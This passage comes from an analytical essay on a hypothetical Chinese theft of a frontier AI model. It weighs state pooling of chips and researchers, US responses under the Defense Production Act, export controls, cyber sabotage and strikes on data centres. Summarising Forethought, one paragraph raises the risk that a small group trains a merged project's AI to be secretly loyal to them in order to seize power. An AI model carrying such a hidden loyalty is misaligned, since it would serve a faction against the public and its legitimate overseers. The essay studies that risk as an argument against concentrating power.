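| Time | 4 years from decree to test | Almost 10 years, the last 2 under the committee | 9 to 11 years to first chips, if the targets hold | About 14 months to a two-month lag |
| Who went without | A country rebuilding after war | A country in and after famine | Mostly other users of skilled engineers | Firms that need AI chips |

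AI 2027's schedule is much shorter than any of the others. Fourteen months after Stalin's decree, the Soviet project hadn't even started its experimental reactor. The comparison slightly understates how fast a modern thief could move, since it can use existing data centres and needn't build an industry first. It applies better to the parts of the plan that need new factories. A government that begins building its own lithography machines after a theft won't have them until long after the stolen model is out of date.

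The bomb design the Soviets copied also kept its value. It dated from 1945 and still worked in 1949. America had well over a hundred bombs by then, but even a few gave Moscow a weapon it had lacked. A stolen AI model used for research, by contrast, loses value as the victim's models improve. A state that wanted the model for one task, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's software, would be closer to Stalin's position, though the enemy could use newer models to fix those weaknesses.

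Who owns the scarce input matters too. Kurchatov's physicists worked in state institutes, and no Soviet company needed uranium to serve customers. Zhou's committee gave orders to ministries that owned the factories. China's AI chips and many of its best researchers are in private firms, whose customers would notice if the chips were taken away. Huawei shows that a private firm can lead a secret national project, but it needs the machines for its own business, whereas Alibaba or ByteDance would be giving up chips to help a rival.

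These cases also make crash programmes look more reliable than they are, because people remember the ones that worked. All five major powers tried to develop an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and only America had one before it ended. Ord attributes much of America's success to political commitment. The American project spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Concentrating resources made an enormous difference to the project, but America had far more resources to concentrate than its rivals, just as it has far more AI chips than its rivals today.

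## Could Beijing order one project, and would it want to?

Unlike the Soviet and Chinese bomb projects, a single AI project would need the chips and researchers of private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, because the state's own data centres wouldn't add enough. State-run organisations may hold 35% to 45% of China's chips, a rough guess based on Caijing's incomplete spending figures. If their utilisation were 80% of a private firm's, all of those chips would do only 1.1 to 1.4 times the work of a firm with 25% of the national stock.

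### Laws that reach the chips

China's broadest tool is the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010. Once the national legislature's standing committee decides to mobilise, governments can requisition private facilities, equipment and premises, but must compensate the owners. In an emergency, the State Council and the military leadership can start immediately and inform the committee at the same time. These terms clearly cover data centres. But the law applies only when China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, and America would learn from a public order that something unusual had happened. Beijing doesn't appear to have used the law on an AI firm.

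The National Intelligence Law of 2017 suits a secret project better. It obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep quiet about it. Agencies can also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they have to return and pay for. The law doesn't mention AI chips, though an agency could take over a data hall as part of a building. That could get a small team its machines and some expert help within days. Holding most of the country's chips for years would require a loose reading of the law, although no Chinese court is likely to stop the security services. Because recipients must keep such demands secret, outsiders can't tell whether any AI firm has received one.

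Regulators often get their way without requisitioning anything. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. The CAC can block a launch immediately, but it can't use this power to take weights or chips, so the power is mainly useful as leverage. In November 2020 regulators halted the payment company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was to start, and few founders have openly defied them since. A company that needs approval for every product would find it hard to refuse if regulators asked for half its chips.

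### Keeping weights and researchers at home

Beijing is also preparing controls on the models themselves. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the export-control list, including the weights and source code of the strongest models. One threshold, for models trained on data the state considers sensitive, is 2 trillion weights, about the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Running a covered model abroad would count as an export, but open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Such rules would keep covered weights in China but wouldn't transfer them to the state or to a rival company.

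China already limits foreign travel by some AI researchers. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank. On 15 September, new rules allowed exit bans on anyone who might endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Within weeks, the approval requirement extended to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays (吳, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

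Leaving China early doesn't always put a company beyond Beijing's reach. Manus, an AI start-up, had already moved from China to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta unwind the purchase, and Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country during the investigation.

An exit ban takes effect within hours, but it only stops researchers from leaving the country. To staff a single project, the government would have to persuade researchers or their employers to accept transfers. A list of the few hundred people who matter most would make that much easier, and officials now seem to be compiling one.

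### Influence inside the companies

The Communist Party expects any organisation with at least three Party members to form a Party branch, and all the large technology companies have Party committees. These committees decide major questions at state firms, but at private firms their formal role is to guide and supervise. They can therefore pass on the leadership's wishes and identify reliable staff at a private firm, but they can't order its chief executive to give up a data centre.

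The state also buys small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Larger sums are now going into AI laboratories. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported in October 2026 that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined DeepSeek's latest funding round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the company in an earlier round, in mid-2026, by leading the investment himself.

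State investment extends beyond DeepSeek. *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026) cites PitchBook data showing that state-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten per year before 2018. Meanwhile, deals by foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture investment in 2018 to about 20% in 2023 (Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*). A founder who relies on state money will find it harder to refuse the state, though a minority investor can't normally take a company's chips.

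Of Beijing's powers, control over chip purchases is the most likely to produce a large pool. The government has already restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, and President Trump claimed that Beijing had largely refused to let companies buy the H200 because it wanted China to develop its own chips (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Trump has motives for saying this, but ChinaTalk's report of H200 orders stuck in regulatory limbo supports him. The same officials could approve imports for only one buyer, or tell Huawei whom to supply first.

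The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Instrument | What it could move | Speed | Known use on AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation law | Chips, buildings, staff | Days, after a formal order | None |
| Intelligence law | Expert help, premises | Days, in secret | Unknown |
| Model licensing | Nothing directly, but gives leverage | Immediate | All public chatbots |
| Export controls on models | Keeps weights in China | Months | Draft |
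| Travel approval | Keeps people in China | Hours to days | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Manus |
| Party committees | Instructions, some staff | Weeks | Present in large firms |
| State shareholdings | Board votes, information | Months | ByteDance, DeepSeek |
| Control of purchases | New chips | Months | Limits on H20 and H200 |

Beijing can therefore quickly stop AI companies from doing things, and it often does. But there is no public record of it making an AI firm hand over chips, weights and staff for years. The law itself is unlikely to be the obstacle, though.

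### Who would give the orders?

The most likely leader is the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, whose head, Ding Xuexiang, already oversees the chip strategy. The commission would need several bodies that don't usually share power to work together. The Ministry of State Security would probably hold the stolen weights. The planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry run the computing network and know where many of the chips are. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) deals with the model companies, and the military would want the model for its own purposes.

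Only Xi could settle disputes among all of these. The obvious solution would be a small committee with his authority, like the one Zhou Enlai ran for the atomic bomb program. Beijing could set one up in days without announcing it.

### Does Beijing want general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has become a top priority of the Party. He traces the goal from a 2017 national plan that included general AI models, through a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists to enter unexplored areas of AI, to local programmes from 2020 onwards. For example, Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore new paths to AGI and to manage computing power across several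 clouds.

RAND describes the discussion of AI in Beijing as less abstract than Washington's talk of a race to AGI, and more concerned with factories, health care and robots. China's official aim for 2030 is an AI industry worth $100 billion that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries.

The two sides draw on the same documents. After the Politburo's April 2025 meeting on AI, Johnson stressed Xi's call to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, while RAND stressed his call for self-reliance in hardware and software. They also differ over "AI Plus", the State Council's August 2025 plan. American Affairs points to its targets for spreading AI through six key areas, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and notes that it never mentions America or competition. Johnson thinks the plan's emphasis on AI agents and foundation models effectively makes applied AGI a national goal.

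Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Johnson's evidence includes contests for "general AI" applications in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, which drew hundreds of companies and teams. The contests look more like ordinary industrial promotion than preparation for superintelligence.

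The state does fund research aimed at AGI in the stronger sense. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two state-backed institutes in the city. One develops large models with Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other is building a "social simulator", in which AI agents are meant to learn from a detailed imitation of city life. Their researchers expect AI to become general by interacting with an environment, with Party-approved values built in from the start.

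But the Wuhan programme has relatively little computing power. The city's projected capacity for 2025 was 30 exaflops, or about 30,000 H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations. That is under 2% of the chips in China at the end of that year, and Wuhan's chips also serve hundreds of companies. A stolen American language model also might not suit researchers who think such models are the wrong route.

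Johnson makes a good case that Beijing wants AGI, but wanting it doesn't require a single project. By his own account, the state supplies computing centres, funding and standards, and competing firms build the models. Yu (2026) calls this "managed pluralism" in *China's Approach to AI*. The import restrictions are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than speeches. Beijing has accepted slower progress now to build up its own chipmakers, whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI would buy every H200 it could get.

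### How China reacted to the American models of 2026

Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at hacking, gave Chinese leaders a reason to reconsider. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* records mixed reactions. In June, a co-founder of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, told Elon Musk that China would have an equally capable model by the end of the year. The same month, an NDRC official promised to control risks and strengthen prevention. In July, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Xi then praised openness at a Shanghai conference, but also called for monitoring, early warning and human control. Around the same time, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, apparently without close official scrutiny.

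By the autumn the security side had gained influence. The commerce ministry justified the draft export controls by saying that someone might use such models to attack critical infrastructure. In October, the Party and cabinet issued guidelines promising to use the "new nationwide system", China's term for state-led mobilisation of research and industry, to speed up landmark products. They also warned officials against blind investment and threatened to hold them responsible for large losses (The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*), which would give an official reason to worry about committing the country's chips to one laboratory.

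ChinaTalk also described three scenarios for the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In one, the state keeps the model for itself, makes Z.ai its national champion and "persuades" other laboratories to sign over computing power. Four of its writers gave this scenario probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. The sceptics thought Xi had learned from his crackdown on technology companies, and private firms had done too well for the Party to want to take over. The writer who gave 45% cited China's long history of secret strategic projects.

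These estimates show that informed observers can differ by a factor of more than four on how likely a milder form of state control is. They don't give the chance of pooling after a theft, because they concern a Chinese model and the transfer of computing power is only one detail of the story.

### What merging the firms would cost

China's model companies compete fiercely (Lin 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*), and competition corrects bad bets. If Beijing had picked a champion in 2023, it would probably have chosen an established company such as Baidu, but ChinaTalk now names Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot as the leading laboratories. A single project could run several teams in parallel, but its managers would still decide which ones got chips.

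Services would suffer too. If the state took 75% of the 2.4 to 2.7 million H100e in China in mid-2026, everyone else would have 600,000 to 675,000. ChinaTalk estimated that services needed 431,000 at the end of 2025, so demand could have grown by about half before services ran short. But China's daily use of AI models, measured in tokens, nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). That growth has probably used up the spare capacity, even though language models account for only part of the 431,000 and newer ones may need less computing power per token.

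Researchers might leave or put in less effort. The Straits Times warns that travel limits could push ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier in their careers. Those who stay could do the minimum for a project led by a former rival, especially if the project wiped out the value of their shares. Moonshot was recently worth about $50 billion and plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*).

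In the earlier production function, with σ at 1 and no theft, a 2.4-fold increase in chips makes research about 1.5 times as productive. Losing a fifth of the research labour would lower that to 1.4 times, and losing 58% would erase the gain. However, the function treats researchers as interchangeable, and the best ones have the most options.

If the project were secret, Chinese laboratories would also publish less. They learn from one another's open models, and American companies such as Airbnb now build on those models. China would give up that influence abroad, and firms outside the project would lose a source of ideas.

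Merging has benefits beyond the extra chips. Laboratories could stop repeating each other's failed experiments and share the work of adapting models to Huawei's chips. The state could also restrict sensitive methods to people it had vetted. But secrecy would be hard to maintain at first, because China's leading researchers know one another well and would notice if colleagues disappeared.

Companies can get some of these benefits while remaining separate. Global Times reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had a new SenseTime model running on their hardware the day it was released in November 2026. For a government without a stolen model, this kind of cooperation looks like the better choice.

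### Would a stolen automated researcher change the decision?

A stolen model would strengthen the case for pooling. Copies of it could replace some of the researchers who left and explore different approaches, although copies that think alike are a poor substitute for rival teams. Each extra chip would add research labour as well as capacity for experiments. The state would also have a strong reason to limit the number of firms involved, since every company that received the weights could leak them or reveal the theft.

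China's recent difficulties make stealing a frontier model more tempting. Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the possible gap with the best Western models at up to nine months. By the earlier estimate, stealing a model that far ahead would make research about 2.2 times as productive, nearly as large a gain as pooling computing power might bring.

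Time pressure would push the leadership towards using its harsher powers. Filling a large enough campus with new chips would take about five months, on the earlier estimate. By then, the copy would have lost about a third of its value relative to the victim's newest model, at today's pace of progress. Pressing companies to lend chips they already run would be faster but more disruptive.

The government could instead give the weights to one trusted laboratory, lend it chips from the state telecom operators and leave other companies alone. This would cost little and keep the secret among fewer people. The leadership could expand the project later if the model proved useful. I think most governments would start this way, and the Soviet government did much the same with its atomic bomb project before Hiroshima.

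According to ChinaTalk, China's leaders would also have difficulty getting impartial advice, because almost everyone in the country with the expertise to judge such a model has a stake in an AI company. Laboratory heads who expected to lead the project would probably praise the model, and those who expected to lose their chips would find fault with it.

### Warning signs

News reports from October and November 2026 suggest that Chinese AI companies are not consolidating. DeepSeek and Moonshot are raising money separately, and three large companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun building their own models (Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*). There seems to be no public report of a merger between leading laboratories, a joint frontier laboratory or an order to pool chips.

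| Possible sign | Position in November 2026 | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New chips stop reaching private firms | Supply is tight for everyone | Import limits, too little memory |
| A start-up drops a share sale without a clear reason | Moonshot still plans to list | Weak markets |
| Leading laboratories stop releasing weights | Releases continue, with export controls in draft | Profit, fear of misuse |
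| Well-known researchers go silent or move together | Travel limits, no known group transfers | Commercial secrecy |
| Several chatbots ration use at once | Use was growing fast in mid-2026 | Demand outruns supply |
| Rivals open a joint laboratory | Cooperation on chip compatibility only | Lower costs |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so several together are stronger evidence than any one alone. If chip production rose while chatbot companies limited usage and private firms received none of the new chips, a shortage would no longer explain the limits. Silence among researchers has revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

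Even a clear pattern wouldn't prove a theft, because a government that kept its own best model secret, as in ChinaTalk's third scenario, would produce most of the same signs. A small team testing stolen weights on borrowed telecom chips might produce none of them.

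## How could the robbed country respond?

The robbed country still has its model, its researchers and its chips, but it has lost part of its lead. It can try to regain it by pooling its own computing power, cutting off the thief's supply of chips or damaging the thief's project.

In AI 2027, America eventually turns to all of these. Shortly before the theft in February 2027, the President decides against nationalising OpenBrain because tech industry advisers warn that it would ruin the company. After the theft, he sends military and intelligence staff to help guard OpenBrain and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The White House does not draw up plans for pooling and military strikes until August.

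### Pooling in turn

Under the August plan, the government would take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for China. OpenBrain would then have five times as much computing power as all of China, up from twice as much, and 6.7 times the 7.5% share that DeepCent can actually use, up from 2.7 times.

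American pooling would reduce DeepCent's research pace relative to OpenBrain's from a half to about a quarter, assuming the same exponent of 0.7 for converting chips into research pace. If the theft had closed a six-month gap, the gap would return in eight months instead of a year. It would also have taken eight months if neither country had pooled its chips, so American pooling would almost exactly cancel out China's.

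In the slowdown ending, the President carries out a version of this plan in November 2027, nine months after the theft. He shuts down the five largest rival projects and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. America then has 70% of the world's computing power, but 20 percentage points stay outside the pool because the chips are in small clusters, do critical work or would be too hard to secure. The remaining 50 points make the commandable share 71%, close to the 75% assumed earlier for China.

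This works because the rival companies agree to it. Their leaders get a say in running the merged project, and in return they accept token payments and don't sue. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that doing it without the companies' consent would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Consent may be harder to get from companies with public shareholders. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026), and directors of a listed company can't easily give up its main asset for a token sum.

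The real figures leave similar room for pooling. At the end of 2025, the five largest American laboratories used 6.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) between them, of which OpenAI used 1.74 million. At 80% relative utilisation, a merged project would have had 2.8 times OpenAI's computing power. It would have had more than 4 times as much as the hypothetical Chinese pool, compared with about 1.5 times for OpenAI alone. America would also have to combine different types of chips, since most of Google's are its own TPUs.

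### What the Defense Production Act allows

The legal basis for the plan in AI 2027 is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how far the DPA's main powers reach. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to a pool of AI chips.

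| Power | Past use | Possible use in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Put defence orders ahead of other customers' | Regular | Rent chips before anyone else can |
| Make a company accept an order | Largely untested | Make an unwilling cloud company serve the project |
| Allocate materials, services and facilities | Rare since the Korean War | Assign whole data centres to the project |
| Demand information | President Biden's reporting rules for AI companies, since rescinded | Find out who has which chips |
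| Approve voluntary agreements between firms | Munitions, 2026 | Let laboratories share methods and split tasks |

The main legal doubt is whether the government can demand something a company doesn't already sell. Federal agencies have assumed it can, but the text of the Act doesn't clearly allow it, and the Commerce Department's rules normally let companies refuse such orders. American courts have also become more sceptical of claims to sweeping powers based on vague wording. The Supreme Court recently used that reasoning to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

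On this reading, chips are the easiest resource to pool. Cloud companies already rent them out, so an order to serve a national project first would resemble the Act's ordinary use. An order to close a rival's research programme or hand over its model weights would be much easier to challenge. Researchers at any laboratories closed by such an order could also resign.

The US government has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against an AI company. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use Claude without the company's restrictions, which rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Officials said they might otherwise invoke the DPA or declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare reported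 that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by that Friday, and that it chose the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban instead.

The dispute was about terms of use and did not address chips, so the law is as uncertain as before. It does show that a leading laboratory may refuse even when the government threatens it directly. But Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour, and other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms by then.

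Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act are a gentler option, but they take longer. They let companies cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. In June 2026 Trump used one to bring munitions makers together (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), but it took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. At today's pace of progress, a stolen model loses about half its relative value in eight months.

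The Act may not last. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that it was due to expire in December and that experts warned it was untested on frontier models. It has critics on both sides of politics. After the threat to Anthropic, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support (*Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the free-market Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Congress has renewed the Act many times, but it could add new limits at the next renewal.

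Existing federal programmes do little of this pooling. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data, with companies as partners. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with him in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. Neither requires a company to give its chips to a rival.

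### How large could an American project get?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, considers a project that pools private companies' chips and spends the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did. Apollo's peak share, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion a year.

Berg and Ho estimate that such a project could have 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. If it used them all for 100 days, it could train a model with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI report examined whether training runs could reach roughly this size by the end of the decade. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would bring such runs forward by about two years.

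Much of the gain would come from consolidation alone. Even without extra spending or faster construction, they expect the largest project to get four to five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of normal growth. That is more than the 2.5-fold gain in AI 2027, which leaves many chips out of the pool. The gain would happen only once, as it would for China.

The estimate of 27 million chips already looks low. The five largest American cloud companies owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell 23 million in 2026. If the five cloud companies keep their share of the world's total, they will own about 30 million by the end of that year.

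The power estimate also looks low. Berg and Ho expect the project to need 7.4 gigawatts, which new gas plants due in 2027 could supply. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, 27 million H100e would need about 30 gigawatts. Newer chips are more efficient, but they would have to be about four times as efficient to need only 7.4 gigawatts. The project could avoid much of this problem by leaving chips in data centres that already have power and giving each site its own task.

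Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could both prompt such a project and deprive it of chips. They don't predict that the government will start the project. Very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, and adding chips doesn't speed those trials up much.

### The case against a single project

A theft might give Washington the political shock it needs to pool the country's AI computing power. In chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", Aschenbrenner expects that discovering Chinese infiltration of American AI labs could help bring about a national project. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima similarly pushed Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program.

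Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against merging the laboratories, mainly because that would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill to expose its mistakes or abuses, and little commercial reason to offer its best models to the public. It would also work closely with the government. A small group could then use the AI to seize control of the country, perhaps by training it to be secretly loyal to them. Checks and balances would help, but the people in charge could remove them more easily than they could remove competitors.

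Forethought also doubts that a merger would increase America's lead. More bureaucracy and less competition might slow research, and China could respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. This argument is much weaker if China has already stolen the weights and pooled its chips, because it has then done most of what a merger might provoke, though it could still blockade Taiwan.

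Pooling computing power in one project would leave fewer systems to guard and could bring more government help with security, but the project would be a more attractive target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that such a project would need far better security than laboratories now have. It also warns that a national project built from today's parts could contain hidden Chinese components that let Beijing spy on its data centres or disrupt them. It says America could reduce this risk, though with trade-offs. If the government pooled the chips before fixing these weaknesses, it would give the thief a better model to target.

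Some designs fall between a merger and the present arrangement. Forethought suggests a central project that does only safety tests and the first stage of training, then shares models close to its best with several companies. This would pool the chips that must work together and leave much of the rest to competing companies. But every company with a copy would need strong security, which is hard to arrange quickly after a theft. Forethought calls its note rough and says its conclusion would change if, for example, only one project could be made secure or China lacked the chips to respond.

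### Cutting off the thief's chips

A ban on new chips doesn't affect the chips a thief already has. China will probably have 3 to 3.5 million H100e at home by the end of 2026. Suppose its own factories add 900,000 in the following year and smugglers add 480,000, about as many as in 2025. If America stopped all the smuggling at the start of that year, China's stock at the end of it would be about 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Its research would be about 7% slower, using the exponent given earlier. If America would otherwise have allowed a million H200s into China, blocking those too would raise the reduction in China's stock to about a quarter.

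The effect on a central campus would be larger, because the easiest way to fill one is with new chips. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the new supply in this example, so without them the campus would take about 50% longer to fill. Smuggled chips are also among China's best for training, so measuring the loss in H100e understates it.

China's own factories limit the effect of a ban, but they still depend on imports, since about a third of Huawei's expected 2026 chips need stockpiled or smuggled memory. Those chips equal about 300,000 H100e, if they are as powerful as Huawei's average. America could reduce Chinese production by stopping the smuggling of memory, although Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out anyway.

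Rented chips are quicker to cut off, since their owners can end access in days. Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad. The stolen model wouldn't be running on these chips, but losing them would force some of the companies' work onto chips in China. If half of the rented work moved, it would occupy about 15% of China's domestic chips. The share the state could command might then fall from 75% to 60%, and the gain from pooling from 2.4-fold to 1.9-fold. This would hurt the project sooner than a ban on new chips, unless Beijing let the companies go without the lost computing power.

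Washington has started to restrict both. Since 16 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the rental loophole, passed the House of Representatives in January but stalled in the Senate.

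Four days after the licence rule took effect, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, saying "China will take all of them". He hadn't yet told his staff about the idea (WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*), and only Congress can impose a tax. Such a tax would reduce the capacity that Chinese companies can rent, but it could also slow America's own growth. About three-quarters of voters in the 2026 midterm elections said they opposed a new data centre in their community, so companies might struggle to replace all the lost capacity at home.

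Enforcement is the other weak point. ČT24's *Trump chce udržet datová centra v USA, firmám hrozí obřími daněmi* describes new revelations that powerful Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies despite a federal law meant to prevent it. The revelations set off disputes in the administration and a rush to tighten the rules. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, America requires every chip to have tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. These controls might stop later smuggling but would do nothing about the older chips already in the pool.

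A country that already restricts chip sales heavily has less left to cut off after a theft. Harsher controls might push China towards action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. The United States could then lose access to more chips than it had denied China.

### Can hackers slow the project down?

America's first cyberattacks in AI 2027 fail because China has sealed off its main site. In the scenario's security supplement, Dean uses RAND's five security levels, where level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. He also estimates each side's hacking horizon. This is the length of hacking task that its AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a team of five top professionals. The figures follow the scenario's race ending.

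| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's security level for weights | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's security level for weights | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon as a multiple of DeepCent's | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 50 |
| Slowdown of DeepCent from sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain from sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

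DeepCent is far behind OpenBrain in security at the end of 2025, at level 1.2 against 2.7. It catches up within a year because the state moves DeepCent's work to one site, cuts outside connections and separates the staff into small groups. OpenBrain has sites across the country that must exchange data quickly, so it can't do the same without slowing its research.

Attackers can still do damage by corrupting training data or planting a fault that engineers take weeks to find. Even the threat of this slows DeepCent, because it has to check its data repeatedly. But by Dean's reading of a poll of ten people at a security workshop, an attacker would need a hacking horizon about 10 to 50 times longer than a rival's to slow that rival by a third. OpenBrain doesn't have that advantage until December 2027, ten months after the theft.

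By then sabotage has less effect on who is ahead. OpenBrain's research speed-up is 1,000 and DeepCent's is 200. Without sabotage, DeepCent's would be about 333, still only a third of OpenBrain's. In this forecast, cyberattacks work best when the attacker is already well ahead. Just after a theft, both sides have the same model to help them attack and defend, so the victim should expect little from hacking alone.

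These numbers are guesses about an unfamiliar kind of conflict, and the poll was tiny. A pool made of many connected data centres, like China's real computing network, would probably be easier to hack than the sealed site in the story, but it would be much harder to destroy.

### Striking a single site

In August 2027, the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) has 5 million of the 6.2 million H100e that DeepCent uses. A strike that disabled the site would remove four-fifths of DeepCent's computing power and slow its research to about a third of its former pace. If the same computing power were spread evenly over fifty sites, destroying one would remove only 2%.

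A campus drawing 4 gigawatts is also impossible to hide from satellites. An attacker could disable it by hitting the power lines, substations or cooling instead of the chips. But the CDZ stands beside a nuclear power plant, so a mistake could release radiation, and China might treat any attack as the start of a wider war. A strike could destroy the machines running the stolen model, but China would still have copies elsewhere.

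In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. Each state knows this, so none should try. By this argument, a large national project is dangerous for its owner because rivals can see it and have a strong reason to stop it.

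Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage of an AI project has to come before the rival succeeds, and outsiders may not know how close the rival is. No obvious line separates ordinary research from a bid for dominance. The attacker also can't be sure of causing a long delay, while the target can spread out its chips or hide its progress. A leader may not believe that a rival would risk war under those conditions.

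AI 2027 partly supports both sides. China is frightened enough to seek a treaty, and in the slowdown ending it considers going to war unless America agrees to slow down too. But neither government stops its project for fear of an attack, and America's early cyberattacks only make China more careful. The theory also applies to both countries, so if America put half the world's computing power into one project, China would have a reason to attack that project or Taiwan's chip factories.

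### What divided ownership costs and protects

When several companies own a country's chips, the leading company can use only part of them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain would have 2.5 times as much computing power if the country's chips were pooled. Rival companies also repeat each other's failed experiments, and each needs protection from spies.

The robbed country could get some of the missing computing power more easily than through a merger. If OpenAI stopped serving customers after a theft, it could roughly double its research capacity without taking chips from anyone else. The government could compensate OpenAI for the lost revenue, and OpenAI could resume service later.

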